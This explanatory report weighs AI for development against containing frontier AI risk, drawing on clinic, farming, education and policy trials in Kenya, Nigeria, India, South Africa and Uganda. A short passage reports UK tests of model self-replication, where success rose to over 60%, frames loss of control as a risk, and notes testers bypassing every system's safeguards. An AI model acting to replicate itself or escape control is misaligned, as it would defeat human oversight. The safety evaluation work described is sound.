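# AI for development and the containment of frontier AI risks: where the two aims conflict

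## What development aims and frontier risk each ask of AI

AI for development is the use of artificial intelligence to improve health, farming, schooling and public administration in countries the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income. Containment of frontier AI risk is the effort to keep the most capable AI systems from causing severe harm, often by releasing them slowly, to few users, or not at all. Many of the same governments, donors and companies pursue both aims, which usually do not interfere with each other. The aims conflict when wider access to AI raises the chance of severe harm, or when a precaution against severe harm keeps a useful tool from people who would benefit from it.

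### A clinic that wants a decision aid

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu county, Kenya. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Much of the work falls to clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior colleague to consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from conditions that health care can treat occur among people who had already reached the health system. This is why such a clinic worries about the quality of care as well as its reach.

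Penda's answer is a tool called AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study that Penda ran with OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, describes it as a safety net. The clinical officer types the patient's notes into the clinic's electronic record. The software passes them to a large language model, a kind of AI that takes in and produces text, and shows the officer any likely error in the notes or the clinical decisions. The most serious errors trigger a red alert, which the officer can ignore. Michigan Public (2026) reported on one officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits the tool with helping her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect.

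In a trial with 9,691 patients, Agweyu and colleagues found that AI Consult was safe but did not significantly reduce treatment failures. The model cost about four US cents per patient.

The clinic wants a model that is good enough at medicine, costs cents per visit, can handle the way local staff write their notes, and will still be available next year. It did not need the newest system to start. The trial began in April 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then nearly a year old.

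### A developer that holds a model back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that it did not plan to offer its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because of the model's skill at finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. One flaw, which let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, had been in that operating system for 27 years, even though OpenBSD is known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

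Software makers need to find and repair such flaws before criminals use them to break in. Anthropic therefore gave the model to a group of large technology firms and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could search their own code first. This head start is a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders get a powerful model before its wider release. By early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the company was adding some 150 organisations.

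Only about nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with new guardrails, to everyone, but kept Mythos 5 for vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI, whose model checks notes in Nairobi, similarly gives unrestricted use of its strongest hacking models only to vetted security researchers, governments and corporate partners.

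Penda's clinics lost nothing when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, because their tool ran on an older model from another company. The two aims conflict when a health service wants a model that its developer hesitates to release, or when a rule meant for models like Mythos also applies to models like GPT-4o.

### Frontier models and frontier risk

GPT-4o and Mythos Preview are general-purpose models, which can do a wide variety of tasks, unlike a program that only reads eye scans. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4o was one in 2024 but no longer is. Developing a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

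Frontier risk is severe harm that the most capable models could cause or enable, chiefly through misuse or loss of control. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, for instance with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes an experiment in which people without expertise wrote laboratory plans for viral recovery, a procedure that yields live virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), though a feasible plan is still several steps short of a weapon.

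Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The UK testers track skills that such a system would need. In simplified tests of self-replication, where a model must, for example, buy computing power to run copies of itself, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. By then, the testers had not seen a model try to replicate itself unprompted.

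Vetting customers helps a good deal against misuse but much less against loss of control, because that danger comes from the model's own behavior and could appear inside the company before any customer uses the model.

Arguments about a particular release often depend on its marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the additional risk relative to a baseline, such as existing non-AI technology. A model that can only repeat a public textbook adds little risk. The 2026 edition describes a weakness in this test. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a long series of small, individually acceptable increases can add up to a large one.

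### What "access" can mean

People who call for wider access to AI can mean different things. A model turns inputs into outputs using its weights, which are numbers that the developer sets in training. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and people reach it through an app or an API (application programming interface), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them after release.

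| Kind of access | What the user can do | What the user needs | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using an app | Ask questions through a finished product | A phone and a connection | Monitor, change or withdraw the model |
| Calling an API | Build new software on the model, as in AI Consult | Programmers and a budget for usage fees | Monitor, change or withdraw the model |
| Holding the weights | Run the model on local machines, adapt it, keep data at home | Chips, electricity and engineers | Nothing, for copies already downloaded |
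| Training one's own model | Decide everything, including the training data | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model | No outside provider exists |

The boundaries are less sharp than the table suggests. The 2026 expert group counts seven levels, including an API that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples). Most developers who publish a model's weights don't release the training data and code, so others can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it. Such open-weight models are not open source in the strict sense.

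Few developing countries can consider training a leading model. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Public debt also leaves many governments little room for costly AI industrial policy, which is why the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) recommends adoption as the opportunity within reach. That leaves a choice between hosted and open-weight models. Munga's *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026) describes this choice for African developers as a practical one of affordability, access and agency.

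None of these kinds of access produces a benefit by itself. The United Nations panel distinguishes access from adoption, by which it means fitting AI into daily work with the necessary skills, data and organisation. A clinic that has an excellent model but no specialist to refer patients to gains little from its access.

### Where the aims collide

The clearest conflict is over who may use a model. A health ministry, a start-up and a rural school all gain if anyone can sign up. A developer that fears misuse wants to know its customers, and an organisation without a compliance department or contacts at the company will probably find vetting harder than a bank does. Proposals for benefit sharing, which aim to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits, face the same conflict. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and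 Dennis) lists the spread of high-risk capabilities among the possible drawbacks. Much depends on whether safeguards can distinguish a clinician's question about a pathogen from an attacker's. The UK testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried, although for some kinds of malicious request they needed 40 times as much expert effort on one model as on another released six months earlier.

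The two aims also conflict over who should hold a model's weights. A hospital with its own copy can keep patient records in the building and adapt the model to a minority language, and no foreign company can take the copy away. But the developer can't see what other holders do with their copies, and a skilled user can remove the safeguards with further training. The United Nations panel rates a developer's ability to limit misuse of an open-weight model as "almost none". It rates that ability for closed models as "maximum but currently insufficient", so keeping the weights private gives the developer more control, but not enough to make the model safe.

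People who care about development disagree about how fast the frontier should move. A slower frontier gives software makers time to repair flaws and governments time to write rules. But the cost of building a system with a given level of ability has historically fallen quickly as methods and computing improved, so a slowdown might also delay good medical models that cost almost nothing. Clare and colleagues note that redistributing the computing power and other inputs that AI development needs could itself slow progress at the frontier and delay scientific gains. A slower frontier may be a large loss for someone waiting for AI to help discover a new malaria drug, though it matters little to someone who wants only what GPT-4o already offers.

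Finally, the provider of a hosted model may be able to switch it off. This helps containment, because a provider that discovers a dangerous use can block the customer, repair the model for everyone or withdraw it. But it is a weakness for a government that has built the model into its clinics. Each service that depends on a foreign provider's goodwill reduces the country's AI sovereignty, its ability to choose, run and change the AI systems it relies on. Clare and colleagues warn that leading AI states may use such dependence to influence the countries that receive their systems, and note that some of the leading states would count this as an advantage. If a model's weights are open, nobody can switch it off everywhere, including a provider that has good reason to.

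### The cost of delay and the cost of catastrophe

Some people begin from the harm caused by delay. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) opens with obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed in the early 1600s and kept secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device, and within a decade forceps were part of standard practice. Volvo, by contrast, filed an open patent for the three-point seat belt in 1959. Other manufacturers copied the design, and the belt has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whoever invented it.

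Applied to AI, the reasoning is that people in poor countries are dying now of treatable conditions and capable models could prevent some of those deaths, so every month of waiting has victims, even if nobody can name them. The strength of this argument depends on how many deaths a model would prevent, and the Kenyan trial gives reason not to assume a large number. The forceps story illustrates the harm of withholding a technology, but it is an imperfect parallel for the risks of releasing AI, because nobody could have used forceps to attack a hospital. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh grant that AI may not yet be necessary for human rights in most ordinary uses, and they treat the control of risks as a separate and probably valid concern.

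Others start from the risk of catastrophe. A pandemic or a wave of cyberattacks would also harm poor countries, and the United Nations panel judges the global South disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse because it has less capacity to absorb and limit the damage. Safeguards also work less well there, since models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data. AI Consult runs inside a cloud-based record system, so an attack that took down the records would also disable the tool.

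Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. Download sites can delete a dangerous open-weight model, but they cannot delete the copies that people have already made. A developer that waits can still release the weights later. The UK testers add that strong safeguards on the leading systems can create an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when attackers can use it cheaply, which societies can use to prepare.

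A death from delay is irreversible too, so irreversibility alone does not seem to settle the matter. The argument from irreversibility is also much stronger against open weights than against hosted models, which a provider can withdraw. A person who fears catastrophe above all can support Penda's use of GPT-4o without contradiction. Disagreement is hardest to avoid over the newest models, whose general skill could make them more useful both as medical advisers and as tools for an attacker. For these models, it matters a great deal how much a clinic would gain over the model it already has.

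## What trials of AI in health, farming and public services have found

How much a clinic would gain from a newer model depends first on whether models of this kind help anyone, which researchers have begun to test. Some studies measure errors in clinicians' notes or weather forecasts, or marks in exams. Others measure patients' recovery, harvests or household income. Errors and marks are much easier to improve, and most of the positive results so far are of that kind.

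### What happened to Penda's patients

Agweyu and colleagues tested AI Consult by randomly assigning 103 of Penda's clinical officers either to work with the tool (52 officers) or to use the same electronic record with the tool switched off (51 officers). Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know the patient's group, judged each reported event.

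Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group, but the 16 clinics were not evenly represented in the two groups. One busy clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and under 9% of the control group's. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. Since the interval includes 1, chance could explain the difference.

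A conclusion of "no benefit" would be a little stronger than the result supports. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. An effect that large is barely consistent with the data, but a smaller one could easily be real. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so it would have about 2,000 fewer failures annually if that estimate held up. Deaths and hospital stays were too rare to compare (17 patients in the control group, 14 in the AI group). Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

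The tool did change what officers wrote and, to some degree, what they prescribed. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost, though Agweyu and colleagues caution that the model's fee is only part of the cost of running such a tool. Officers with the tool did not use antibiotics more correctly, nor did they diagnose more high blood pressure or child malnutrition.

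Officers also often did not fully follow the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The panel judged the officer's response clinically justified in just 28%.

### Why the earlier study looked better

Eleven months before the trial appeared, Korom and colleagues reported much better results for nearly the same tool, also running on GPT-4o.

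| | Earlier study (January to April 2025) | Later trial (April to July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Officers with and without the tool | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
| Visits or patients | 39,849 | 9,691 |
| Coaching to act on alerts | Yes, from March | None added |
| Notes that physicians graded | 5,666 | 2,000 |
| Result for the notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high, of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times |
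| Result for patients | 3.8% not feeling better after eight days, against 4.3% (not significant) | Treatment failure 2.2% against 2.0%, adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (not significant) |

The two studies mostly agree. Notes improved in both, and neither detected a change in how patients fared. The earlier study was received as good news because its main outcome was the notes, while the later one was received as disappointing because its main outcome was how patients fared. Penda assigned officers to the tool at random in both, so the quality of the comparison does not explain the different reception. OpenAI funded the earlier study and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation paid for the later study, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Three Penda staff are authors of both papers.

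The notes improved without patients doing detectably better, probably in part because the graders saw only the notes and not the patients. Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, score the written record of each visit. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A fuller note is likely to score better even when the patient gets the same treatment. The graders also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. But fuller notes can't explain all of the improvement. The graders found fewer wrong prescriptions in the AI group, and the fall in antibiotic spending during the later trial is consistent with that.

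*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that an earlier version of the tool, which ran only when an officer pressed a button, reached fewer than half of 78,366 consultations in mid-2024. Penda then rebuilt it to run automatically in the background, but this was not enough without coaching. In the first month of the earlier study, officers with the tool made only about 4% fewer treatment errors, with a confidence interval from an 11% fall to a 3% rise. They left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same rate as colleagues who could not see the alerts.

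Penda responded by naming a champion in each clinic, tracking unresolved alerts, and telling each officer how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20%, and the 13% reduction in treatment errors comes from this period. Agweyu and colleagues added no such incentives, because they wanted to measure the tool under routine conditions. A ministry that installs such software without these measures would probably get a result closer to theirs.

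Care at Penda was also hard to improve further. In 2019 and 2020 Penda added simple, non-AI reminders based on fixed rules to its record system. Within a year, adherence to treatment guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, helped by other quality work at the time. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the same tool might do more in weaker clinics. That is plausible, but weaker clinics also tend to lack the record system and managers that made the tool work at Penda.

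The control group may have received some of the benefit too, since officers who share a clinic talk to each other. The trial also began only four days after the earlier rollout ended, and Korom and colleagues had seen officers learn from the tool, with the share of visits that began with a red alert falling from 45% to 35%. If some of those officers were then assigned to the control group, they would have kept what they had learned.

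Perhaps the largest reason is that most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway. About 98% of patients in both groups of the trial had no treatment failure, so better decisions could improve outcomes only for the remaining 2%. Some harm also takes longer than 14 days to appear. Untreated high blood pressure causes damage over years, and a heart defect like the one Njeri caught could easily go unnoticed at a two-week check.

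Asking patients how they feel does not solve this. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate drugs sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones, perhaps because the first group had got the medicine they came for.

In the earlier study, one patient in each group died after the tool had raised red alerts. The officer treating the control patient could not see the alerts. The patient in the AI group was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the alerts recommended oxygen. It is unclear whether the officer saw them, because red alerts did not display reliably in those first weeks. The reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable. Two cases are weak evidence, but if the tool has a large benefit, it could come from preventing deaths like these, which are rare enough that measuring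 the effect would take many patients.

### A second opinion in Kano

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, checked health workers' written plans against examinations and tests of the same patients. At two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers with a three-year diploma examined each patient and wrote a plan of tests, diagnoses and drugs, which they could revise after a large language model commented on it. A physician then examined the patient afresh and treated them, and later graded both versions of the plan without being told which one came after the AI's comments. The team also offered many patients laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, whose results did not depend on anyone's opinion.

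The study ran from January to May 2025 with 660 patients. Because of a software error, physicians at first always graded the unassisted plan before the assisted one, so comparisons based on their grades use only the 491 patients seen after the error was fixed.

The health workers reported that the tool helped them give better care to 95% of patients, and they changed their prescriptions for 54%. Physicians who had met the same patients noticed very little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the AI's comments reduced that share by 0.9 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance. The shares of plans with missing drugs and missing care instructions fell slightly, by 2.5 and 2.2 points. Tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

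The effects on laboratory testing were also mixed. Health workers originally wanted malaria tests for 54% of patients, although only about 3% had an abnormal result. After the AI's comments, they wanted them for 50%, but they also added urine and anaemia tests, which did not significantly increase the number of cases found.

The most useful comparison covers just 59 patients. The team picked them because the physician had rated the original plan as harmful or had seen a big change between the two versions. Academic physicians in Kano read these patients' notes, much as the graders had done for Penda, and found errors in the AI-assisted plans 16 percentage points less often than in the originals. The physicians who had examined the patients saw a drop of under 4 points, which could be chance.

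Patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure seem to account for most of this gap, because the academics expected more benefit than the on-site physicians did from the extra care that the AI recommended. Abaluck and colleagues leave open who was right. The academics had more training and may have foreseen risks that the on-site physicians missed, or the on-site physicians may have better judged what more aggressive treatment would achieve for their patients. Either way, people who read notes and people who see patients can judge the same tool differently, which weakens the earlier Penda study as evidence of better care.

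The Kano result is limited by the lack of health outcomes, since no patient received the care that the health workers' plans described. Many patients were also sicker than a community health worker would normally handle; the workers said they would have referred 77% of them to a physician. The tool was a prototype, and the workers did not get the seven weeks of coaching that Penda gave its staff in the earlier study.

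The model made about 3.75 recommendations per patient, and these were about as likely to move a worker's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. Workers followed roughly a third of the recommendations and picked out the helpful ones only slightly better than chance.

### Monsoon forecasts and farm chatbots

In the largest deployment of AI in farming, India's agriculture ministry sent weekly forecasts of the monsoon's local arrival to 38 million farmers in 13 states in 2025. The date matters because a farmer who sows after the first rain can lose the crop if a dry spell follows. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system was built from two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AIFS. Both models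 predict only weather, so neither is a frontier model, and restrictions on general-purpose models would hardly affect them.

Aitken and colleagues worried mainly about sending farmers a forecast worse than what they already knew. Forecasters usually compare a new forecast with the historical average date, but a farmer whose field is still dry in late June knows that the rains are late. The team therefore built a statistical model of what a sensible farmer would expect, which updates the odds each week that the rains do not come. In one region, if the monsoon has not arrived by 26 June, the historical average gives a 9% chance of arrival in the following week, while the updated model gives 42%.

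Against this tougher baseline, the AI models' forecasts alone were not good enough to send out at longer lead times. The team combined the AI models with the statistical model, and the blend outperformed both. One week ahead, its probabilities were about 15% more accurate than the updated baseline's, measured by the Brier score, and some advantage remained up to four weeks ahead. Precision Development, a partner in the programme, says that in 2025 the system also correctly predicted a 20-day pause in the monsoon's northward progress.

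Michael Kremer, a University of Chicago economist who helped design the forecasts, says they likely generate more than $100 for farmers for each dollar the government spends, according to Precision Development. This figure is a projection, so it does not show whether the farmers earned more. There is better evidence that farmers act on forecasts. In an earlier study, University of Chicago researchers gave a local forecast to about 250 Indian villages, and the university says that farmers respond to accurate forecasts by changing their decisions.

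Aitken and colleagues argue that trials should measure whether farmers change their decisions, and that yields or profits from a single season can mislead. A forecast of dry weather might persuade a cautious farmer to buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a good year. If the rains then turn out well, the farmer harvests less than the neighbours, although buying the seed was a reasonable precaution. Changes in decisions are also easier to measure with a small sample, because yields depend on many other things.

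The argument is sound for one season if farmers understand the forecast correctly, since a farmer who misreads it may also change plans. It does not show how large the benefit is, which a ministry needs to know when choosing between forecasts and, say, cheaper fertiliser. Following farmers over many seasons would help measure the benefit.

Chatbots that give farmers advice have so far produced mostly evidence of satisfaction. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, report on five such tools in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. A farmer can ask a question aloud in a local language. Software turns the speech into text and translates it, a language model answers with the help of farming documents and data on weather, soil and markets, and the system reads the answer back. In a study of 800 farmers, the tools had a net promoter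 score of about 60, which is high. (The score is the share of users who would warmly recommend a product minus the share who would not, so it runs from −100 to 100.)

60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) draws on interviews with 450 Kenyan users of Farmer.Chat, a chatbot from the non-profit Digital Green. Interviewers asked farmers whether they remembered their last few questions to the chatbot and what they had done about the answers. Ten per cent reported problems, mostly technical ones such as slow responses.

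These surveys have no control group, and satisfaction has been a poor guide elsewhere. Penda's officers gave AI Consult a net promoter score of 78, and the health workers in Kano were nearly unanimous in their praise.

Researchers have registered trials that should give firmer answers. One, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, covers 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, and will measure how access to Farmer.Chat affects yields and household income. In *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026) plan to compare kinds of AI advice on fertiliser, including advice that explains how uncertain the returns are, among 1,680 maize-growing households in northern Nigeria. A trial in Ethiopia, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), runs until January 2028.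 Governments that expand farm chatbots before then will have little firm evidence that the chatbots work.

### Chatbots and exam results

In education, results depend largely on whether students still have the AI when they take the test. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) surveys experiments in which some students had AI and others did not, and both groups were then tested without it. The experiments range in size from 77 medical interns to 839 high school students in Turkey, and include one in which 759 secondary school students in Nigeria practised English with or without a chatbot.

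An experiment at the Technical University of Munich shows why the exam conditions matter. Researchers randomly assigned 452 beginners in programming to do a 90-minute exercise with a specialised AI tutor, with ordinary ChatGPT, or with no AI. Students with either kind of AI did better on the exercise. On a supervised test without AI, both groups scored about the same as the control group, with differences of −0.07 standard deviations for the tutor and −0.01 for ChatGPT. The researchers analysed only 275 students after exclusions, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. In a physics experiment in the same survey, three forms of AI help raised end-of-term exam scores by 0.03 to 0.21 standard deviations, but none of the gains was statistically significant. A gain at the top of that range would be worthwhile in most schools if a larger trial confirmed it.

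Medical interns at Sun Yat-sen University in China spent two weeks on a children's heart ward with either ChatGPT-assisted teaching or ordinary bedside teaching. The two groups' exam scores did not differ detectably, but both were near the maximum, so the exam could hardly have revealed a benefit from ChatGPT.

The trials with interns and Munich students are weak evidence about a secondary school with one teacher for a very large class. Students in Munich who go without AI still have lecturers, textbooks and each other. A chatbot might add more where students have little or no other help, but finding out requires a trial in such schools. A score gain is also an intermediate result, like a better clinical note. It would take far longer to learn whether the gain leads to more years of schooling or a higher wage.

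### A national policy with invented sources

There are fewer trials in public administration, and one prominent case from 2026 is a failure. South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy, which the government published for comment on 10 April. The news outlet News24 then checked the references, and at least six of the 67 were to academic work that did not exist, according to WeeTracker's *AI-Generated Fake Citations In South Africa’s AI Policy Serve Major Blunder*.

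The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April after an internal inquiry confirmed that it contained invented references. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes him as saying the "most plausible explanation" is that staff included AI-generated citations without checking them. He did not name the AI tool, so nobody outside the department can say whether a better one would have avoided the mistake. Language models invent references, but the drafters could have caught these by looking them up. The Next Web points out that the draft went through civil servants, consultations with experts, ministerial review and Cabinet approval without anyone verifying the sources.

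This has happened outside South Africa too. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations slipped into official or semi-official documents. Such cases show the harm an unchecked error can do, but not how often AI helps government offices, because a sound memo drafted with AI does not make the news.

The South African draft would have set up several bodies to oversee AI, including a dedicated commission (Semafor, *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources*, 2026). The government formally withdrew it in June, and the public will not see a new version before March 2027, according to *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026). Problems with a few references, which someone could have checked in an afternoon, have delayed the country's AI rules by nearly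 a year.

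## How capable a model these uses need, and what waiting costs

Neither Penda's clinics nor India's monsoon forecasters needed a frontier model to get started. How much such services would gain from the newest models depends on the frontier premium, which is how much better the best systems are than open-weight or other cheap alternatives. The larger this premium, the more a country loses by getting the newest model late.

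### How much better the best models are

A study in Rwanda measured how much better stronger models perform at work similar to Penda's. Community health workers wrote requests for clinical advice, which five language models and a group of local doctors and nurses answered. Evaluators scored the answers out of 5. According to *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, every model outscored the clinicians when answering in English. Google's Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by 0.83 points on average, which puts the doctors at about 3.73. The last column below uses that baseline to show each other model's lead over the doctors as a share of Gemini-2's lead.

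| Model | Type | Score out of 5 | Lead over local doctors | Share of the best model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2 | Hosted | 4.56 | 0.83 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | Hosted | 4.53 | 0.80 | 96% |
| o3-mini | Hosted | 4.49 | 0.76 | 92% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 4.16 | 0.43 | 52% |
| Meditron-70B | Open-weight, medical | 3.99 | 0.26 | 31% |

A clinic would have lost little by switching from one hosted model to another, but with either open-weight model it would have lost about half the advantage or more. The scores measure written answers, though, and the evaluators seemed to like the models' long, structured replies, as the graders of Penda's notes may have. Open-weight models have also improved since. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model narrowed from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations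 over the period it covers.

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared nine models on oncology decisions in May 2026, and the cheap ones did surprisingly well. For three of the nine, no other model was both cheaper and better, and two of those three were open-weight (GLM-5 and GLM-5.1). The open-weight models tended to be cautious and had "hard failures" at rates of 4.2–7.7%, against about 21% for the bolder closed models. But all nine reached much the same performance limit, so a future model that exceeded it could be worth a lot to a hospital without an oncologist.

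### What holds adoption back first

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that every developing country needs to adopt existing AI tools and adapt them to local conditions, while only a few need to advance the frontier. The Bank asked governments, 24 of them in low- and lower-middle-income economies, what limits their use of AI. For services that deal directly with the public, the main obstacles were skills, internet access and the lack of tools in local languages. In back offices, the main obstacle was data. The published list of obstacles did not include inadequate models, so the survey could have detected that problem only through the answers about language.

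ChatGPT is much the same product everywhere, but by April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted it, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. These percentages exclude the 2.2 billion people who are offline, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). A stronger model would probably have done little to close the gap, unless it worked much better in local languages.

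In sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools had no regular electricity in 2024 and 68% had no consistent internet connection. A hosted model is of little use in such a school, however capable it is. Some developers build for bad connections. Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana, works by text message on basic phones. The World Bank reports that two half-hour sessions a week over eight months produced nearly a full year of learning, at about $5 per student. Crane AI Labs has built a Swahili model that works offline. In Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*, team member Bakunga advises other developers to "stop waiting for perfect internet infrastructure". For clinics without specialised chips or a fast connection, *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) recommends models with only 2 to 7 billion parameters. It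 also warns against choosing a small model for its consistency, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Price keeps people waiting too. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted programming costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek, a Chinese one. The price of a given quality of model falls over time. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of models at the highest level on a test of graduate-level science fell by a factor of 31 per year, and the price of those at the lowest level by a factor of only 1.7. At the faster rate, a ministry that can afford a model only at a tenth of its launch price has to wait about eight months, even if the model is open to everyone from the first day. Zenobia Chan, in The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia,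 the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), thinks a two-tier market may emerge, with frontier models for those who can pay and "good enough" ones for the rest. She says price matters more than small differences in benchmark scores to many public agencies and small firms in the region.

Staff and workflow also matter. At Penda, the tool did little until managers coached officers to act on its alerts, and most model upgrades would probably have helped less than that coaching.

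The World Bank describes a screening tool for diabetic eye disease that rejected more than 20% of the photographs nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from the lighting in its training images. A more capable general-purpose model would not have changed the lighting in the clinics. Kapur and Rosenberg argue in *Closing the Adoption Gap* that this gap between what AI can do and what it does in practice is a more consequential problem than frontier capability, particularly where resources and state capacity are limited.

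### Uganda's Sunflower

A model's ability matters most directly to people whose language it handles poorly. Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages*, reviewed 20 models and found support for 41 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages. The chief executive of Sunbird AI, a Ugandan developer, expects big technology companies to ignore most of Uganda's languages because there is no money in them, according to the China Media Project.

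Sunbird AI built Sunflower, a language model for the 40 or so languages of Uganda, on Qwen 3, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Alibaba. The paper *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team scanned out-of-print books, textbooks and language guides, and transcribed over 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station, Simba FM. The cleaned text came to about 750 million characters. Training the larger version of Qwen 3 further on this text took about eight hours on eight high-end chips. The team then trained it on sample instructions, and on pairs of good and bad answers, to reduce invented facts and repetitive loops.

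For the test, professional translators put 100 sentences into each of 31 Ugandan languages. The team scored each model's translations with chrF, which measures how closely the characters match a human translation (1 is a perfect match). Sunflower scored highest in 24 of the languages.

| Model | Into English (chrF) | From English (chrF) | General knowledge in three African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
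| Sunflower-32B | 0.435 | 0.357 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.408 | 0.301 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.354 | 0.235 | 64.8% |

Averaged over both directions, the unmodified Qwen 3 scored 0.192 and Sunflower scored 0.400. A modest amount of local data and computing power therefore doubled the score and put a small model ahead of Google's and OpenAI's.

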